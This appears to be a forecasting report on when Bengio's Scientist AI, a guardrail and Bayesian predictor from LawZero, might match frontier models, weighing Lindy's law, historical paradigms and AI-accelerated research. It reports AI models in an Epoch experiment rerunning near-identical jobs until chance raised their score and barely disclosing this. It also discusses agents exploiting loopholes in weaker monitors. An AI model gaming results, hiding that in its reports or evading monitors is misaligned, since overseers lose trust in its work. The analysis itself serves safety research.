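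Choosing only famous successes also favours the theory, because it leaves out large datasets that produced no breakthrough. Image diffusion reverses the pattern. When it beat GANs on ImageNet pictures in 2021, the method was 6 years old and the dataset was 12. The method's dates are little disputed, since *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization* (2022), a paper on designing mechanical structures, also says that diffusion was introduced in 2015 and beat GANs in 2021.

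Wissner-Gross also suggested in 2016 that the algorithms and hardware needed to write long creative works, or to complete standardised exams at a human level, might already exist. Language models did both within about seven years. They needed enormous collections of text, but they also needed the transformer, which did not exist when he wrote.

### Lindy's law

Lindy's law offers another way to forecast a wait, using only age. Something that has lasted *a* years has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting more than another *t* years. A book in print for 40 years has an even chance of staying in print for 40 more, and a one-in-three chance of 80 more.

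In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander applied the law to AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a reply to people who dismiss the risks of human-level AI because it would need a paradigm beyond today's language models. Alexander dates the last advance of that size, the transformer, to 2017, so a = 9 and the median wait for the next is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/(9 + 3) = 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of an advance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within about five. Dating deep learning from AlexNet in 2012 would shorten that median to 14 years.

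Alexander is forecasting when an important new paradigm will appear. Scientist AI has already appeared but has yet to become competitive, which can take decades. Neural networks trained by backpropagation appeared in 1986 and did not become competitive until 2012. Alexander expects the delay between the two to be short from now on, because laboratories already have the computing power to scale up a new idea.

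The formula can still serve for the second question if its assumptions hold. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how it can arise even when nothing about the object changes with age. Suppose a method has a constant chance k per year of a first win, but nobody knows k, and every value from 0 to some maximum K is equally likely. For a given k, the chance of still waiting after T years is e^(−kT). Averaging over all values of k gives

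(1 − e^(−KT)) / (KT)

which is close to 1/(KT) once T is large. The chance of waiting t more years after a years without a win is therefore about

[1/(K(a + t))] / [1/(Ka)] = a/(a + t)

Each year without a win is evidence that k is small, so the estimated wait grows even though the method's real prospects stay the same. The average further wait is infinite under this formula, so only the median is useful. Ord points out that the pattern holds only if k could be very close to zero. If we knew that every method had at least a 2% chance per year, waits of many centuries would be much rarer than the formula predicts. Good data on similar cases should largely replace the formula. For example, millions of recorded lifespans give a better estimate of how long a 90-year-old will live than Lindy's law does.

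Alexander defends the law as the default under complete ignorance. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he imagines walking past a geyser. Another eruption within the hour seems likely if a sign says the last one was 10 minutes ago, but very unlikely if it says 100,000 years ago. The reasoning works because the walker arrives at a random moment, and is unlikely to arrive just before the end of such a long gap.

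The physicist J. Richard Gott used the same idea to estimate how long civilisations last. *How to Select Observers* (2020) objects that his result holds only under a particular prior over lifetimes, which his first analysis left out. People also hear about research proposals such as Scientist AI because they are new, rather than at random moments. The formula would give a method proposed yesterday an even chance of a first win by tomorrow.

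The formula's result for a Bayesian world-model system depends on which age is used. Bayesian neural networks are 34 years old, GFlowNets are 5, and Scientist AI, which Bengio set out in 2025, is not quite 2. The table below rounds Scientist AI's age up to 2, so its figures are slightly lower than the formula would give for its exact age. The last column uses the Kaplan–Meier estimate from the nine cases instead of the formula.

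| Class | Age | Median further wait | Win within 3 years (Lindy) | Win within 10 years (Lindy) | Win within 10 years (nine cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural networks | 34 | 34 years | 8% | 23% | too few cases |
| GFlowNets | 5 | 5 years | 38% | 67% | 29% |
| Scientist AI | 2 | 2 years | 60% | 83% | 29% |

The nine cases do not support the prediction from Lindy's law that the youngest methods have the best prospects. When each method was two years old, the law's formula would have given it a 60% chance of a first win by age five, but none won that early. Five were still waiting at age 10, when the formula would have given each an even chance of winning by age 20. None did, although reinforcement learning missed by only a year. Including the transformer would add one very quick win, but the formula would still fit the cases poorly.

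The law may be too pessimistic about old methods, because research now moves faster, so the chance of a win per year could be rising. Ord's analysis includes the case where that chance grows in proportion to a method's age. The probability that a method of age a still has no win after t more years is then (a/(a + t))², and Bayesian neural networks' chance of a first win within ten years rises from 23% to 40%. Under the original formula, treating them as a two-year-old idea instead of a 34-year-old one raises the chance from 23% to 83%.

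## How much of Scientist AI is new, and how far it has got

How long Scientist AI should take depends partly on how much of it researchers still have to invent, which its developers have described differently. In April 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI was "very close to the current design" of the leading systems. In September, LawZero (2026) announced funding for a "fundamentally new form" of advanced AI.

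*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design, which combines a program that relabels text, a predictor, an explainer and a guardrail.

### Claims and facts

A language model learns to continue text as people would, including by making their mistakes. Scientist AI's training data would separate what people say from established facts. A program would rewrite every source as statements that are either true or false, each in one of two forms. The factual form would cover direct measurements, proven theorems and program outputs. Almost everything else would become a "communication act", which records who said something, when and where. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" can be true.

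Engineers would choose one form for a whole source, such as a database of computer-checked proofs, so nobody would have to judge each statement. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the facts matter more for teaching the network what the factual form means than for their content. Users could then ask about psychology or politics in the same form, even though nearly all the data on those subjects would be communication acts. The network would give the probability that a statement is true rather than imitate what a person would say about it.

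### Why so many people say the Earth is flat

The predictor is the network that estimates posterior probabilities. The explainer is a second model that proposes unobserved statements that could account for the data. When the data contain a claim, the explainer must include that claim among its proposals. For a post that says the Earth is flat, it must propose "the Earth is flat", and it might add "the writer belongs to a group that shares this belief". The predictor then gives each proposal a probability.

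Suppose the predictor starts by treating a flat Earth and a round one as equally likely, and the data contain a thousand posts that say the Earth is flat. The chance of finding so many might be 90% if the Earth is flat and 30% if it is round, since a group of people would then have to share a false belief. The probability of a flat Earth rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If the data also contain measured sunset times from distant cities, and these have a probability of 90% on a round Earth and 0.01% on a flat one, the probability of a flat Earth falls to 0.03%. Another thousand posts would hardly raise it, because the group would keep posting whether or not the belief was true.

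Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that current language models rarely endorse conspiracy theories either. Bengio agreed but argued that they reproduce the general population's biases. If so, the flat Earth example illustrates the method well but would be a poor test of it. A better test would use errors that most people make.

The explainer also helps answer questions after training. Suppose the predictor initially gives a mathematical conjecture a 60% chance of being true. The explainer proposes an outline of a proof, and the predictor gives the outline a 70% chance of being correct. The conjecture is certain if the outline is correct, and the predictor gives it a 40% chance otherwise. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 82%. Training is supposed to remove inconsistencies like the gap between 60% and 82%. In practice, the program would average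 over several proposals, and it could show them to the user as reasons for the answer.

### The guardrail and the safety argument

Before releasing an answer, a surrounding program also asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if the program releases the answer, and how likely it is if the program doesn't. The program withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of the harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by more than a set threshold.

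In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a recipe would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.75, from −4.60 to −0.85. With a threshold of 1 for this increase, the program would return no prediction. The same check could block an action proposed by another company's AI agent.

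The predictor's training must not depend on what happens as a result of its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly on purpose. Developers may include the consequences of past answers as ordinary observations in the data for a later training run, but they may not use them to reward the predictor or to choose which version to keep.

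Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even behind the guardrail:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

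They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together. For a guardrail to let a mental health chatbot harm 100 users, for example, it might have to misjudge 100 dangerous replies to each user. If these 10,000 mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is only an illustration, since one flaw in a network could cause thousands of related mistakes. Researchers cannot calculate C or R directly. A search for dangerous predictors could show that R is too high, but finding none would not prove that it is low.

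### Old parts and new ones

| Part | Already in leading systems? | What the design specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer or other network | yes | whichever works best |
| Gradient descent | yes | the standard method |
| Raw text, proofs and program outputs | yes | largely the same sources |
| Relabelling | no | requirements, but no finished algorithm |
| Training objective | no | where its minimum must lie, but no formula |
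| Explainer | partly, as written-out reasoning | its role and the rule about claims |
| Guardrail | partly, as monitoring models | when to withhold an answer, with harms and thresholds left to people |

Bengio is right that most of the machinery exists, and those parts need little further work. But the paper doesn't give a finished version of relabelling, the objective or the explainer, so counting the parts underestimates the remaining work.

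Scientist AI also fits the definition of a paradigm used for the earlier cases, because relabelling changes how the system represents data and the objective changes what the network learns from them. It is unusually similar to the current paradigm, which should help it reach the frontier. But text diffusion is also similar, and after five years it is still behind on quality.

### What the paper leaves open

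The missing training objective is probably the largest gap. Bengio and colleagues require it to be zero when the predictor matches the Bayesian posterior exactly and positive otherwise. They cite earlier work with GFlowNets as an early implementation, but do not give a formula for a system of this scale. Training can compare the predictor's probability with the truth when a statement is observed, but there is no right answer to compare with when it is unobserved, such as a statement about a person's real motive. Training can still check that the probabilities are consistent with one another, but consistent probabilities can be wrong, so the objective must also tie them to the data and to the prior, which favours explanations with short descriptions.

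The paper's accuracy results also depend on a strong assumption. Bengio and colleagues define a failure as a confident answer that the exact posterior does not support. With a tolerance of 10%, for example, the predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, but the proof assumes that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions users ask. Getting a large network to do this with a reasonable amount of computation is the problem that has held back Bayesian neural networks for more than three decades. The paper lists efficient approximation of the posterior as future work.

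Two further assumptions are about language. The first is that the best explanations of what people say will usually involve facts about the world, because a single fact can explain many statements by different people. The second is that the network will learn to interpret factual statements as people intend them, even on subjects where it has seen almost no such statements. Both are plausible, and Bengio and colleagues say researchers should test them.

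Even if all its assumptions hold, the safety argument covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It does not cover people who misuse honest answers, isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents built around the predictor. The exact posterior could also underestimate a danger if the data contain too little about it. A network might still encode knowledge that it cannot express in words, and the explainer would not reveal that knowledge.

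### Bengio's case for a short wait

Bengio expects Scientist AI to take less than a decade because little has to change. Only the objective and the data processing are new, so the project can use the best network design available and adopt other researchers' improvements in memory or in learning from new data after training. He compares the new training to pretraining, which already works well at large scale, and expects the cost to be similar. Wiblin suggested that using Scientist AI as a separate monitor would roughly double the computing bill, because a company would have to train two equally capable models. Bengio accepted this as a rough estimate, though he thinks a guardrail could need less computing because it specialises in predicting harm.

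Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same data and computing power. The explainer would break an argument into statements that the predictor can check one at a time, whereas a language model's written reasoning can sound convincing without supporting its conclusion. He also expects a system that learns causes to cope better with unfamiliar situations, because the laws of physics stay the same when circumstances change.

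The paper's argument about capability is more limited. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could recover an ordinary language model's predictions by asking the predictor how likely the document is to continue with each possible next word. Relabelling therefore need not destroy any information that a language model uses. But this does not show how much computation the predictor would need to learn the same skills, and they say they have not tested whether current training methods are good enough.

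LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its press release for the paper, that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The supporting argument is that greater accuracy leaves less room for coordinated deception among predictors trained towards the same posterior. It does not show that such a predictor would be as capable as a leading language model.

### Objections and replies

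The main technical objection is that nobody can calculate the exact posterior for so many statements. Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy results apply as data and computing power grow without limit, that the explainer reduces the error by focusing on a few relevant statements, and that the system can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

Declining to answer helps with safety but not with usefulness. If an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions a day and the guardrail is too uncertain about 5% of them, the agent is interrupted 50 times a day. Companies might respond by raising the threshold until the guardrail blocks very little. Declining to answer also requires the system to detect when its estimates are unreliable. Izmailov's results on damaged photographs suggest this may be difficult, although they concerned a network's weights, not statements about the world.

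Another difficulty is that Scientist AI gives up reinforcement learning, because its rules exclude rewards for achieving outcomes in the world. Wiblin noted that language models were knowledgeable long before they could navigate a website, and that making them useful in practice took a great deal of extra training. Bengio replied that the predictor could learn from records of any agent's actions and their results, without acting itself, and could then estimate which action would probably achieve a goal.

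This is a reasonable way to acquire practical skills, but it is unclear whether it would work as well, because records made by other agents may contain few examples of the situations that Scientist AI's own choices would lead to. The rules do seem to allow some training of this kind in mathematics, where a program can reward the explainer for steps that make the predictor more accurate.

Wiblin also asked whether a network that had learned facts mainly from mathematics and science would be any good at psychology or politics. Bengio answered that if it failed, it would give probabilities far from 0 and 1. A predictor close to the exact posterior should behave that way, but a poorly trained one could be confident and wrong. Researchers would find this hardest to detect in unfamiliar subjects.

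Wiblin asked why the leading companies were not investing in Scientist AI if it was more capable. Bengio thought they did not understand the proposal, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their existing methods. History gives this some support, since few computer vision researchers worked on neural networks shortly before AlexNet. But companies also ignore many ideas that never succeed, so their lack of interest is weak evidence for or against Scientist AI.

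Capability matters even for a guardrail because, as Bengio acknowledged, an agent could find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself. His long-term solution is to build the agent and the guardrail from the same network, and to train the agent not to exploit questions on which the guardrail is uncertain. Until then, a Scientist AI guardrail would have to monitor agents whose training other companies controlled.

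### The planned tests

LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. In the first, it would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch, using the new objective and relabelled data. It would then compare their honesty and capability with those of ordinary open-weight models of the same size, trained on the same data. These models would be too small to compete with leading systems, but the comparison would be fair. Repeating it at several sizes would be more informative, because a small gap at one size could widen as models grow.

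In the second, LawZero would fine-tune an existing pretrained model, which means continuing its training with the new objective and data. Preferably, the model would not yet have undergone reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning costs much less than training from scratch and would produce a more capable model. But the formal safety guarantee would no longer apply, because the original model learned by imitating people's words, and some of what it learned could remain. Bengio hopes to show that deception falls steadily with more fine-tuning while capability stays the same.

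Early experiments revealed a problem with measuring capability. Bengio said that a little fine-tuning on any data lowers the benchmark scores of most open-weight models. He suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A drop after Scientist AI training could therefore have nothing to do with the new objective. One solution would be to fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same text in the ordinary way and compare the two models' scores.

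Bengio and colleagues also propose tests of the relabelling that need fewer resources. Researchers could ask about a claim as both "X is true" and "someone said X", and check that the answers differ when they should. They could also translate or rephrase a statement and check that its probability stays the same.

### LawZero in late 2026

Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero started with US$30 million in June 2025 and had raised more than US$35 million by that August. In April 2026 Bengio still put the total from philanthropy at about US$35 million. He thought hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions.

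The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reported that the Canadian government had promised to support LawZero, and on September 16 Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. That is enough for the experiments Bengio described, but not for a full-scale model. In July, LawZero (2026) had announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI.

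LawZero's research team is small by the standards of the leading companies. The July paper has 16 authors, ten of whom list LawZero as an affiliation. But the organisation is growing. The Logic reported on December 1 that LawZero had chosen the head of a policy centre at McGill University to lead its expansion into Berlin.

LawZero has published a design and a safety argument for Scientist AI, but apparently no results from a trained predictor. In April, Bengio named the relabelling program and a small or fine-tuned guardrail as the next steps. The July paper still had no finished relabelling algorithm. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail. Bengio expects the agentic version to take longer, possibly "more years than months".

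## How long a Bayesian world-model system might take

Scientist AI could become useful long before it matches the leading systems. The easiest goal is to build a guardrail good enough for a leading company to use on its best models. A harder one is to fine-tune an existing general-purpose model with the new objective without making it less capable. The hardest is to train a model from scratch that matches the best systems of its day. These goals differ so much in cost and difficulty that each needs its own forecast.

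### What each finish line requires

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. LawZero's planned small models have fewer than about 10 billion weights. Training a model with 10 billion weights on the 2.3 trillion tokens that LLaDA used would take 1.4 × 10²³ operations, or about 96,000 hours on an H100 graphics card running at 40% of its rated speed. The run would cost about $240,000 at $2.50 per hour, the price Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) use in *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI systems design experiments.

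The table extends this estimate to the other two finish lines, assuming that fine-tuning takes a tenth of the original training, roughly what Google DeepMind needed to convert Gemma 4 to diffusion.

| Finish line | Model | Operations | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | 10 billion weights, from scratch | 1.4 × 10²³ | $240,000 |
| Fine-tuned model | leading model, a tenth of its training repeated | 10²⁵ | $17 million |
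| Full-scale model | leading model, from scratch | 10²⁶ | $170 million |

These are this report's own estimates, and each covers a single successful run. Bengio's figure of billions of dollars for a full-scale model is plausible, because leading models use more than 10²⁶ operations and developers also pay for experiments, failed runs and salaries. If the new objective needed eight times the usual computation, as text diffusion can, LawZero could pay for the guardrail run, at about $2 million, but not for the full-scale run, which would cost about $1.4 billion.

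The evidence required also differs. At the same rate of false alarms, a guardrail has to catch more harmful actions than existing monitors do, including those by agents trying to get past it. Showing this takes many tests. A guardrail that misses 1% of harmful actions still has a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row, so a developer needs about 300 independent cases without a miss to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. For a miss rate below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000. Even then, the result applies only to attacks that resemble the test cases.

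A fine-tuned model has to become more honest without scoring worse than a copy fine-tuned in the usual way. The tests should include long chains of reasoning, where DiffusionGemma lost far more performance than on a broad exam. Comparisons between smaller models have to come before a full-scale model, because few investors would spend billions without them.

### Do later paradigms mature faster?

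Some researchers expect any successor to deep learning to mature faster than deep learning did. AlexNet ran on two gaming graphics cards in 2012. Within seven years, the field had specialized chips for neural networks, free software such as PyTorch, models with over a billion weights and a large trained workforce. A successor would inherit much of this, along with investors already willing to spend millions on training one model. By this argument, it should mature in less than seven years.

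However, the seven years are counted from AlexNet's win, which came 26 years after the 1986 backpropagation paper. The four paradigms that reached the frontier got there zero, one, two and nine years after their first wins, so for most of them the long wait came before the first win. Scientist AI has not had a first win, and its developers cannot assume that one is close.

Infrastructure should also shorten the earlier wait if a lack of computers and data caused it, as it mostly did for backpropagation. Text diffusion is a good test because it had transformers, fast chips, huge text collections and mature software from the start. It beat ordinary language models on speed after four years, much sooner than neural networks had any comparable success, but it was still behind on quality after five. Ordinary language models had the same infrastructure, so it gave text diffusion no advantage over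 them.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which a leading laboratory could now do quickly. But he expects laboratories not to risk new paradigms while language models still improve with scale. If progress stalled, he thinks they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had. Scientist AI might then be tried quickly, but we can't put a date on that without knowing whether and when progress will stall.

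Computing power also doesn't remove the need to improve the method. The first working version of a paradigm is usually weak, and finding better ones takes many experiments. Image diffusion took five years to go from blurry pictures to sharp ones, even though computing power was probably not the main obstacle. Some researchers think instead that a new paradigm may achieve little until its last component is in place, and then need hardly any further work. That could be true of a design unlike anything in use, but Scientist AI can start from existing models. Its early versions should therefore do something useful, and gradual improvement seems more likely.

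### A model of catching up

Suppose a challenger is g months behind the incumbent and improves r times as fast. After t months, the incumbent has made t months of further progress and the challenger has made rt. They are level when rt = g + t, so

t = g / (r − 1)

A challenger that starts 36 months behind and improves twice as fast as the incumbent catches up in 36 months. In that time it makes what would be 72 months of progress for the incumbent, enough to cover the original gap and the incumbent's 36 further months.

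AI that helps with research changes the speeds of both the incumbent and the challenger. If those speeds are a and c respectively, expressed as multiples of the incumbent's speed before AI helped, the wait is g / (c − a).

| Effect of AI on research | Incumbent's speed | Challenger's speed | Months to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 36 |
| Doubles both speeds | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| Doubles the incumbent's, raises the challenger's by 50% | 2 | 3 | 36 |
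| Doubles the incumbent's, raises the challenger's by 25% | 2 | 2.5 | 72 |
| Doubles the incumbent's only | 2 | 2 | never |

So if AI doubles the incumbent's speed, it has to make this challenger at least 50% faster to keep the wait from exceeding 36 months.

The starting assumption that the challenger improves twice as fast is generous. A challenger can move quickly while it copies what the incumbent's developers have already worked out, but it tends to slow down when little remains to copy. The incumbent can also speed up. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures of ability, reasoning models brought a one-time jump, followed by progress about two to three times as fast as before. The fourth showed no acceleration. A challenger that had been gaining slowly on the older models could have started falling behind.

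A challenger that shares the incumbent's architecture has a smaller g, because it begins with good networks, chips and software. In 2025 LLaDA, a transformer, matched the broad exam score of an ordinary language model released ten months earlier. Gaussian processes have a very different architecture. A large Gaussian process that Noack and colleagues tested in 2025 was worse at recognising digits than a neural network from 2010, so g was more than 15 years on that task.

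But a small gap can still be permanent. Suppose a challenger always needs eight times as much training compute as the incumbent for the same result, and effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra processors, grows fourfold each year. An eightfold increase then takes 18 months, so the challenger reaches every level of performance 18 months late. If effective compute grew sixteenfold a year, the delay would still be nine months. The curves that Wang and colleagues fitted for text diffusion look similar, with a disadvantage that stays about the same as models grow.

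Fine-tuning leads to a similar fixed delay. If the starting model is six months old, retraining takes four months and the loss of ability sets the system back another five, the result is 15 months behind. Repeating the process with each new starting model keeps the delay at 15 months, as long as someone keeps supplying suitable models. The system would never match the frontier, but it might be acceptable as a guardrail if agents 15 months more advanced could not find its loopholes.

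### How much AI speeds up research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on how fast the incumbent is improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous 19 months (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that combines many benchmarks.

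Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

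Doubling overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally contributes one point of progress a year, then doubling the total from two points to four without faster growth in compute requires algorithms to contribute three points instead of one.

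Finding better algorithms in turn takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour if experimental compute stays the same, so tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the labour needed at four to nine times at the start of the acceleration and perhaps ten times now, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is consistent with this but is hardly an independent measurement.

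The square-root rule also applies to the challenger in the table. If its progress depends only on research, AI has to multiply its researchers' labour by 2.25 to make it 50% faster, because 1.5² = 2.25. With a smaller multiplier, AI lengthens the challenger's wait because it helps the incumbent more. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for the incumbent's acceleration, the challenger would need to become only 20% faster, which would require a labour multiplier of 1.44.

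LawZero could pass either threshold if AI helped its researchers nearly as much as it helps Anthropic's. But Anthropic has more advanced AI assistants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford's point that leading companies have stronger models than the public does and can use far more computing power to run them. LawZero also has less compute for experiments. Under the same rule, quadrupling that compute would double its rate of discovery.

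### Whether AI can help to invent a training objective

METR's figures are for well-specified tasks, where a program can check the result. LawZero's largest missing piece is a training objective that works at scale, and finding one is a more open-ended problem.

TasteVal tests a skill between the two. Its eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning models. In each, an AI system proposes experiments and a second, fixed system writes the code and runs them, so the score depends more on judgement than on programming. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each AI system with the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable results with 2.3 times less experimental compute (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

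The quality of the final results, however, has doubled at a steady rate, about every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' solutions by novelty, and none contained a component absent from the published literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The tasks evidently reward good combinations of known methods.

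In a smaller experiment in *TasteVal*, the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks. This is closer to LawZero's situation, because people developing Scientist AI have no score to consult for statements about things nobody has observed. With the method hidden, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

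Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe the closest test to inventing an objective. Their colleagues at Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to devise a new technique for the later stages of training, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. They compared the results with a recent human method, unknown to the models, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of that method's gains, or 15% after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and disclosed little or nothing about this in their reports. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still failed to match it, so part of the difficulty was carrying out the idea.

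Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and they finished with more than half their budget unspent. The graders knew AI had written these papers, which may have affected their scores, but the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either.

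Two further studies support this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with research published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published research but were far behind on concrete approaches. Scientist AI already has a direction but lacks a concrete approach.

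These tests mostly measure what AI can do alone, whereas LawZero's researchers can supply the ideas and leave the engineering to AI. How much this helps depends on how much of the work is engineering. If half is engineering that AI makes ten times faster, and half is invention that AI doesn't speed up, a project that took 100 days would take 50 + 5 = 55, which is equivalent to multiplying labour by 1.8. That is below the threshold of 2.25, and the challenger in the table would need about 52 months to catch up instead of 36. If only a quarter of the work were invention, the multiplier would be 3.1 and catching up would take 24 months.

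Relabelling seems closer to engineering, since LawZero has stated what the program must do and can test much of its output. AI might also help with proofs about the objective, because a computer can check them. Finding an objective that trains a large network well is harder to delegate to AI. On the evidence from 2026, AI probably shortens LawZero's work considerably, but less than it shortens the work of the companies LawZero would have to catch up with.

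### Ranges for the three finish lines

The ranges below are this report's own estimates. The fast class consists of methods, such as image diffusion and preference training, that spread quickly by using existing computers and networks. The slow class consists of Gaussian processes, Bayesian neural networks, Boltzmann machines and GFlowNets.

| Finish line | Fast class | Slow class |
|---|---|---|
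| Guardrail used by a leading company | 2028–2032 | 2037–2052 |
| Fine-tuned model that keeps its capability | 2030–2035 | 2052 or later |
| Full-scale model equal to the frontier | 2031–2036 | 2054 or later, if ever |

In the fast column, the early date for the guardrail is 2028. This assumes that LawZero demonstrates a guardrail in 2027, as planned, and that a company adopts it a year later, as happened with image diffusion after its first win. The late date is 2032, seven years after the 2025 proposal, because image diffusion took seven years in total. Preference training took five years, which would give a date of 2030.

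For the fine-tuned model, the closest precedent is DiffusionGemma, which appeared five years after the first text diffusion model and still lost some ability. The early date is therefore five years after 2025, and the late date is ten years after. The full-scale range assumes that small comparisons succeed, that someone provides billions of dollars, and that large-scale work starts at the beginning of 2030, 36 months behind the frontier. The early date uses the 18-month wait from the catch-up table, and the late date uses the 72-month wait. If the new objective has a fixed compute disadvantage, there is no projected date for catching up, even in the fast class.

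The slow column is based on the class's combined 110 years without a first win. If each method had a constant 2.7% chance per year, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no win in that time, so 2.7% is about the highest rate that fits the record. At that rate, the chance of a win reaches 25% in 2037 and 50% in 2052. The guardrail's range is therefore 2037 to 2052, and the fine-tuned model's range starts in 2052 because its task is harder. The full-scale date adds the two years that backpropagation took to go from its first win to frontier use. The true rate is probably lower than 2.7%, so all these dates are early for the slow class.

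The guardrail fits the fast class better than the full-scale model does. A guardrail can specialise in questions about harm, plays a supporting role and can decline to answer when it is unsure. A full-scale model has to approximate the posterior for almost any question at a competitive cost, which is much closer to what the slow methods have failed to do. The fine-tuned model could belong to either class, depending mainly on whether LawZero finds a training objective that gives good probabilities without damaging what the original model has learned.

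Prominent forecasts of general AI fall near the start of these ranges. *'It's Soon'*, an October 2026 article in The Free Press Journal, reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expected AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, so by late 2029 at the latest. In November, Digg reported that his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of a "minimal" version of general AI before 2028 at over 50%. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's recent trend into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

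If these dates are roughly right, the guardrail could arrive before general AI only if it came near the start of its fast range, and both later finish lines would come after general AI even in the fast class. General AI would also make the later dates unreliable, because they assume that AI keeps helping with research about as much as it did in 2026. A system that could invent training methods might finish LawZero's remaining research in months, but the leading companies would probably have it first and could use it to improve their own models before LawZero had access.
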